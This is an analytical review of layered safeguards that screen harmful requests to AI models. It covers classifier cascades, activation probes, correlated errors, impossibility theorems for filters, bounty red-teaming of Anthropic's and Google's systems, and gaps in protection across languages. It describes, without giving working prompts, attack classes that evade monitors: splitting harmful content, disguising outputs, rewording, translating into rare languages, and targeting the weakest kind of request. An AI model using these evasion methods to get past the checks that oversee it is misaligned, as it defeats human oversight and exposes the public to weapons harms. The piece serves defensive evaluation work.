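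A disguise can also make a lower threshold nearly useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 93% of the time. When an adversary who knew the defences ran an automated attack, the probe blocked none of it, because the attack had moved the prompts' scores into the benign range. In the extreme case, where disguised requests have exactly the same score distribution as harmless ones, a threshold that escalates 20% of harmless traffic also escalates 20% of disguised requests, which is no better than escalating at random.

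### When both stages make the same mistakes

A second stage built from a similar model is likely to share some of the first stage's errors. In a cascade, shared false positives make the second stage less useful, because its main purpose is to clear false alarms and it can't clear a harmless request that it also misclassifies. Shared misses make no difference, because the second stage never receives the requests that the first stage misses.

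*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) calculates this loss from assumed, not measured, error rates for a cascade that judges whether test attacks on an AI system have succeeded. The first scorer flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones. If 5% of the attacks succeed, only 14% of its flags are correct. A second judge, which flags 85% of the successful attacks it receives and 10% of the failed ones, raises this precision to 57% if the two err independently. Recall falls from 90% to 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85). The gain in precision shrinks as the judge's errors become more like the scorer's, and disappears if the judge repeats them.

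Shared misses matter once the operator tries to escape the cap, for example by adding another classifier to the first tier, as OpenAI did with its activation probes. A harmful request then gets through that tier only if both classifiers miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for two such checks on the same input. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

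$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho \sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Two checks that each miss 10% together miss 5.5% if $\rho = 0.5$, compared with 1% if their misses are independent.

Safeguards can miss many of the same cases, so how well a check performs alone is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 actions proposed by AI agents, all of which should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One judge paired with a layer of fixed text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence, although the rules alone missed more than either judge did. An upgrade that cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth caught nothing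 that groups of three judges had let through.

Combining a rule layer with a language model looks promising on this evidence, but Yang did not test adversaries who adapt to the safeguards. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. On one unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% even though no one was trying to evade them.

Choosing a model from a different company is a less certain remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*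 (2026) found strong correlations among small models on numerical estimates, with no clear difference between same-family and different-family models. Neither study tested detection of harmful requests, where the size of the effect may differ.

Part of the correlation arises because some items are hard for almost any checker. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the harmful task accounted for 71% of the association between most of the safeguards they tested. For Yang's judges, the estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty. Correlated failures also predate language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson asked people to write programs independently from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

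*SAGE* (2026) considers a common cause, such as shared training data, that could make every layer fail at once. If the probability of that common cause may be as high as 1%, adding more layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 1%.

### Average recall and worst-case recall

A published recall figure is usually an average over a test set. Suppose the test set contains several kinds of request, where a kind might be a language, a writing style or a branch of biology. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test set and the classifier's recall on it is $r_k$, the published figure is

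$$\bar{r} = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

An adversary can send only the kind of attack with the lowest recall, rather than the mix in the test set. The relevant figure is therefore $\min_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the first stage's recall on kind $k$ and the minimum is over the kinds that still get a useful answer from the model.

A first stage's average recall can be far from its recall on the kind of request an attacker sends. For example, a first stage might have 98% recall on the kind that makes up 97% of its test set and 30% recall on the rest. Its average would be 96%, the same as the recall of OpenAI's topical classifier, and a reader who saw only that published average could not tell that recall on the rarer kind was so low. If an attacker sent 1,000 requests of the rarer kind, the first stage would escalate 300, and a second stage with 83.8% recall would catch about 251 of them.

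Real safeguards can vary even more. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often each safeguard blocked the same 100 harmful tasks in three forms: as plain requests, after an attack that altered every request in the same way, and after an attack tailored to each request. The last two columns of the table below weight the three forms equally.

| Safeguard | Plain | Uniform attack | Tailored attack | Mean | Minimum |
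|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Activation probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Separate guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

The filter would look perfect in a study that used only the uniform attack. The guard model may also be less dependable than it seems, because only three forms of attack were tested. With the guard model in place, the tailored attack succeeded 3% of the time, while another attack, run with a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time. The lowest recall measured in a test is therefore an optimistic estimate of the lowest recall an attacker could find.

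OpenAI's results also depend on how the test items were chosen. In a red-teaming contest, participants submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two weren't real violations. On the deliberately hard test set, the reasoning monitor's recall was 83.8%. The lower result is the safer planning assumption for an operator who expects determined attackers.

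Worst-case figures can also be too pessimistic, because small groups can score low by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% on each of 30 kinds of request, and the operator tests it on 20 requests of each kind. At least one kind will almost certainly score 80% or lower. The operator should retest the worst groups on fresh examples before treating them as weak spots. Not every attacker finds the weakest kind, so recall in practice probably lies between the average and the minimum.

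### Deferral rules under attack

The theory behind these systems began with classifiers that could decline to answer. In work published in 1970, C. K. Chow studied what researchers now call the reject option. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the best rule is to decline whenever the probability of error is greater than $c$:

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c.$$

A confidence-based cascade applies the same idea to a series of models. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as using the first model whose confidence is high enough. This often works as well as more complicated methods, but if an adversary makes the first model confidently wrong, the system never consults the next one.

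Learning to defer, which dates from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, trains the deferral rule to take account of who will receive the case. A hospital system might learn to pass unusual scans to a radiologist. Liu and colleagues prove that minimizing their learning-to-defer objectives leads to the best possible combination of classifiers and router. The proof assumes that all inputs come at random from one fixed distribution, and an adversary who chooses inputs violates that assumption.

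In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses when an attacker manipulates its routing. The system sent each image to a model or to one of three simulated experts, one of them weak. The attacker had full access to the routing rule and could make small changes to each image. The experiment assumed that these changes didn't affect the model's or experts' answers, so any loss came from misrouting alone. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attacker steered images to the weak expert.

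They then trained the deferral rule to withstand such changes. Accuracy under the steering attack rose to 64.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 67.0%, a loss of almost six points for ordinary users. The guarantee covers only changes below a fixed numerical size. That suits images better than text, where a user can rewrite a whole request and keep its meaning.

Other theory sets no limit on how much an adversary can change an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) lets the adversary choose any test inputs, and proves that a classifier can make few errors on them while rejecting few ordinary inputs. The method compares labelled training examples with a batch of unlabelled test inputs, so it needs that batch before it can decide what to reject.

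A service that answers requests one at a time is closer to the setting of *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026), where an adversary slips chosen inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner may abstain, much as a first stage may escalate. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but abstaining counts only on an ordinary input. Earlier work showed that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its total errors to the order of $\log T$ over $T$ inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the adversary can force on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ errors, even for some very simple problems. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, $\log T$ is about 14 errors and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

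This suggests that an operator gains a lot from knowing in detail what normal traffic looks like. But the learner in this model is told the correct label after every input, even when it abstains, while an operator learns the correct label only for requests that someone examines. Unless the operator reviews some unflagged traffic at random, nobody examines the requests that the first stage let through.

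## Why can a harmful request look off-topic?

Whether a request is harmful depends on what someone could do with the answer, but a first-stage classifier must classify it from only its wording or the guarded model's activations, usually in very little time. An adversary therefore looks for a request that resembles harmless traffic to the classifier but still makes sense to the main model.

### Topic and harm are different labels

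A recipe for a diabetic's dinner is about both cooking and medicine, but a topic classifier has to choose a label for it. This ambiguity is harmless unless a safeguard depends on that choice. The first tier of OpenAI's GPT-5 monitor checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, so it protects against biological harm only when the classifier labels dangerous conversations as biology.

A topic classifier can have high recall and still miss every dangerous conversation, because dangerous conversations are a tiny part of the topic. If 10 of 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous, a classifier that misses only those ten has a topic recall of 99.99%.

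An operator can train the first stage to detect harm rather than topic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's topic filter. The topic filter escalates all biology, so it doesn't have to identify which biology is dangerous, but it can miss a request that hides its subject. A harm classifier can learn some disguises from past attacks, but it has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, which a small model may do badly.

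### Harmful requests resemble ordinary work

Even an undisguised request can be hard to classify. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests look much like defensive security work and somewhat like everyday programming. Their harmless test prompts include "hard negatives", such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities or explain a historical breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts but 14.1% of the hard negatives. It also missed 8.6% of short attack prompts.

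Using a larger model didn't remove the overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 6.7% of the hard negatives but missed 16.0% of the attacks, which looks more like a different balance between false alarms and missed attacks than better classification. Long conversations are also difficult because their purpose may become clear only after several turns. Flash missed 13.5% of conversations that began innocently and turned malicious, and flagged 19.7% of similar ones that stayed harmless.

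The overlap forces operators to choose which errors to accept. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. This weighting is sensible for a service with few attackers, but it makes the weighted error rate a poor guide to security. Flash's weighted error rate was 2.0%, although it missed 6% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

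### A small classifier has less to work with

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that external filters have to accept or reject text quickly, after fairly shallow analysis, while the model behind them can reason at length. A disguised request that takes knowledge or effort to recognize may therefore get past the filter and still be clear to the model. A request in a rare language can do the same. One way to close this gap is to have the guarded model itself assess the conversation, because the assessment then improves as the model does (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026).

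A classifier may also lack context. One that reads only the user's message has no evidence of how the model will interpret it, and one that reads only the answer can't connect vague wording to the question that gave it meaning. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds that a separate guard model has no access to the main model's internal computation, which contains much of the useful evidence.

### Can a filter weaker than the model be reliable?

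Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that nobody can guarantee it in general. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to a language model. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the filter runs much faster than the model;
- its designers can try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals;
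- the filter must accept most prompts from an innocent source, which produces a wide variety of them;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and using more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $n$ has 2,048 bits and $t$ is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the creator needs a few thousand multiplications.

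The proof constructs a model that solves puzzles of this kind, together with prompts that conceal a harmful instruction behind one. To any algorithm without time to solve the puzzle, these prompts are indistinguishable from innocent ones. So if a fast filter flags a share $f$ of innocent prompts, its recall $r$ on the harmful ones satisfies

$$r \le f + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts would catch about 1% of these attacks, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

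The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they add that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule one out. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on external filters alone. It is weaker for a company guarding its own model, because the company can inspect the model and needs a filter only for that one.

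The assumption about speed is realistic. According to the revised version, Llama Guard 4, a widely used guard model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models such as GPT-5. In an escalation design, the assumption fits the first stage best. The theorem would not cover a second stage as powerful as the main model, but that stage checks only what the first stage escalates.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Its key assumption is that harm is defined by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as the long-term effects of a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. This assumption fits explicit weapons instructions poorly, because an expert could recognize the harm by reading them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output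 filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) derive a limit on guards that does not depend on the guard's speed. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. The core of the proof is that an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, and an exact guard would itself be such an algorithm.

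An algorithm can enforce a ban on particular phrases, but none can exactly enforce a ban on programs that would ever take some harmful action. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that judging outputs by their meaning can likewise be undecidable, and that a user can combine several permitted outputs into a forbidden one.

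When a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, but the texts it misjudges can still make up a negligible share of real traffic. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error and doesn't make guardrails useless. They recommend that policies state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary. Estimating such a rate takes experiments, and the most detailed public ones concern Anthropic's classifiers.

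### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In an early test, Anthropic challenged outside participants to find one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, despite more than 3,000 hours of work. The company's wider bounty programme later produced one universal jailbreak.

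Cunningham and colleagues tested the design again and found two classes of weakness. Reconstruction attacks make the request look off-topic by splitting harmful content into pieces that look harmless separately, which the model then puts back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the answer look off-topic by getting the model to disguise it, so that a classifier that doesn't see the question finds nothing wrong.

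Two attacks combined splitting with disguised output. They cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for the long, practical answers that a malicious user would want.

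#### Exchange classifiers

An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by judging the answer together with the question. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the response in small batches as the model writes it. Split content often becomes easier to detect once the model begins to reassemble it. Disguised wording is also harder to pass off as innocent when the classifier has the instructions that produced it.

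Cunningham and colleagues built their classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. They found that an ordinary input classifier worked well in this role without special training. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, mainly because a larger model now checked the output.

The researchers then paid outsiders to attack this system, the older one, and two later designs. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

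| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Safeguard cost (older system = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

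Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

#### The two-stage cascade

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the smaller classifier's threshold much lower, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

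At a third of the second stage's cost per check, and with about 10% of traffic escalated, the first stage accounts for most of the total cost:

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 77\%.$$

Most of the remaining reduction in compute therefore had to come from a first stage that takes less compute to run. The cascade is also likely to be weakest against new kinds of attack, since its threshold was calibrated on known attacks, and catching nearly all of those is little evidence of recall on a new kind.

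The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, since updating the second-stage classifier alone reduced compute threefold.

#### The activation probe

The final system replaces the small first-stage classifier with an activation probe. At each token $t$, the probe takes the activations $\psi_t$ from all layers of the guarded model, computes a weighted sum, and converts it into a probability of harm:

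$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying them takes about 377,000 operations per token on a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Isolated tokens can produce misleadingly high scores, and a single false alarm can cut off a legitimate answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a window of $M = 16$ tokens:

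$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

In use, a running average does the same job and needs only one stored number.

Training also has to cope with labels that apply to a whole exchange, even though the probe gives a score at every token. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

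$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange, BCE is a standard penalty that grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe therefore gets almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

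Roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe beat the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the second-stage one, which Cunningham and colleagues had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more benign scientific requests. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe probably catches some of what they miss. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompt filters doesn't cover the probe, because the probe uses the model's internals, but that doesn't prove the probe is reliable.

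#### The final system

The probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange gives almost equal weight to the probe and the classifier. From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

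In the final red-teaming round, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison. Anthropic's headline figure is a fall of 87%, because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it had published for the first generation. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system, whose clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

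### How far to trust the red-team results

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. The older system and the exchange classifier had 15 high-risk vulnerabilities between them. If both had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time by chance. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the older system's rate of 0.0187.

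Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but a single skilled participant may send thousands of related queries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

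The tests differed in more than the classifiers. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the final one Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. Before testing the two-stage cascade, they also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading guides, which should have made attacks easier. They also stopped deducting credits for queries. This encourages participants to send more queries, which could lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries even if the system were no harder to break.

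Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, increased rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions, which steered what people looked for. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer does not need a universal jailbreak. Simon Willison, a software developer, made this objection to the first-generation test. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The later study counts some partial successes, but an attack that answered five of the eight questions would not count as one of its high-risk vulnerabilities.

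A footnote about the two-stage cascade matters more than any of these details. It reports that no participant in the bounty programme found an attack that answered all eight questions in detail, but that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues presents the same cascade as the production-grade system and reports that no attack in more than 560,000 queries answered all eight questions. That is accurate for the bounty programme, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

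Cunningham and colleagues report no equivalent result for the final system. They thank outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, for work on "various versions". Anthropic has said separately that government testers used an automated system to turn a weaker attack on its safeguards into a universal jailbreak. The bounty results are therefore better evidence that ordinary participants will struggle than that a well-equipped team will fail.

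In December 2025, the UK government reported that its AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though protection varied between companies. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The closest comparison from another laboratory comes from Kramár and colleagues. They studied prompts but not answers, and tested many probe designs on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table gives results for two language models used as classifiers, a simple probe, and the design they selected for further tests. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that another model reworded to seem like a natural part of something innocent.

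| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Simple averaging probe | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The simple probe almost always failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If harmful tokens make up a share $q$ of the prompt and score $s_h$, while the rest score $s_0$, the average is

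$$s_0 + q\,(s_h - s_0).$$

The long prompts in these tests were around 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 200 tokens would make up about 0.02% of such a prompt, so it would barely change the average.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 59% of the time. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

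Cunningham and colleagues use the same basic remedy by smoothing scores over 16 tokens. However, they cut the recorded exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so those tests provide little evidence about prompts as long as Google's.

The selected probe matched Flash on plain short attacks, but it missed 42.5% of rewritten ones, about twice Flash's rate. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Google's results don't support that as a general rule, and neither does Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, in which a probe blocked none of the attacks tailored to each request.

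The disagreement may come partly from what each probe reads. Google's probe has to decide from the prompt, while Anthropic's also reads the answer, where a disguised request may have turned into recognizably harmful content. The subject probably matters too, since cyberattacks overlap heavily with normal programming. Google has put probes informed by this research into its public Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

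## Do rare languages and encoded text get less protection?

Attackers can make a harmful request unfamiliar to a classifier by rewording, translating or encoding it. An Amharic translation may share no words with the English original, and an encoded message can look like random characters, but a capable model may understand both.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the underlying problem mismatched generalization. A developer trains a model on an enormous range of text, including many languages and formats, then uses a much narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. As Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *OMNIGUARD*, the model's general abilities carry over to unusual forms of text, but its safety training does not. The same mismatch can arise between a model and its first-stage classifier, which is usually smaller and trained on less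 text.

The early evidence dates from 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing AI systems, made a leading model much more likely to comply. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users weren't attempting an attack. *CipherChat* (2023) reported that conversations in cipher could get past safety training. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, and results from newer tests are more mixed.

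### An average can hide the gap

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.96 on the 98% of a test set that is in common languages, and 0.50 on the 2% in rare ones. Its average recall is

$$0.98 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.951.$$

The classifier misses half of the harmful requests in rare languages, but this lowers its average recall by less than one percentage point. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, a change that small could easily be due to chance. Only 20 of those requests would be in rare languages, so a separate recall figure for them would also be imprecise. If an attacker can choose the language, the relevant recall is the lowest one, 0.50.

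Published safety results often combine several languages into one average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test of harmful prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of them a low-resource language. Across all seven languages, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of the prompts when accessed through Anthropic's API. If each language had the same number of prompts, six rates of 98% and one of 90% would produce almost the same average.

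### Gaps in the model's refusals

A request in a rare language can fail to trigger the classifier, the model's own refusal, or both. Testing the whole system doesn't separate these failures. Anthropic's results allow a partial comparison, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model, and the company tested Mythos 5 without its deployment safeguards and Fable 5 with them. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of the prompts, within the margin of error of Fable 5's rate, so nearly all the protection on this broad test came from the model itself.

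The most detailed recent study of refusals across languages is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. They sent each configuration 315 prompts in each of ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one.

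English prompts drew the highest rate of unsafe responses overall. Of the 61 configurations, 22 did worst in English, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of prompts, which other researchers had built differently, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English.

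A model might appear safe in a rare language because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that it failed to understand in only 2.2% of cases. Correcting for these cases changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point.

To find out why a particular prompt fails in a particular language, they borrowed a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. In their version, the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

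$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability. The first bracket contains the model's general robustness, $\theta_j$, and an adjustment for how well the model does in the language, $\delta_{jL}$. The second contains the prompt's difficulty in English, $\beta_i$, the language's overall difficulty, $\gamma_L$, and any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language, $\tau_{iL}$. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

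The extra difficulty $\tau_{iL}$ outweighed the language's overall effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. It tended to be highest for prompts about weapons and physical crimes such as theft. A model can therefore do well on average in Swahili and still be weak on particular subjects.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on some attempts and answering it on others. A model's average rate of unsafe responses doesn't show whether repeating a prompt helps an attacker. If the rate is 5% because the same 5% of prompts always fail, repeating a prompt gains nothing. But if every prompt has an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

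A shortage of training text doesn't explain every safety gap between languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) found that most of the open models it tested, especially the smaller ones, were less safe outside English. The lowest scores were typically in Hindi and Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of training text.

### Gaps in the classifier

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language on a classifier. An agent guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes, using the user's request and the agent's work so far as context. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards on 1,220 actions, 352 of them unsafe. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. To estimate how often verdicts change for trivial reasons, they also ran a version that changed only the spacing.

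Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating a request into French changed the verdict more often than altering its spacing did, by 1.5 percentage points. The gap was 3.1 points for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

Smaller and larger guards made different errors. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 percentage points (about 26 of the 352 unsafe actions), for a 9-billion-parameter model on Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall but blocked up to 5 percentage points more of the harmless actions. A few requests accounted for many of these errors. One guard blocked 12% of the actions in a task when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The extra changes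 of verdict occurred mostly where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, so the guards may have been reacting to the mixture of languages.

These losses are fairly small, but the experiment probably understates the problem for a first-stage classifier that screens users' messages. Such a classifier has to find the harm in the translated text, whereas in the experiment the evidence of harm was in the proposed action, which didn't change.

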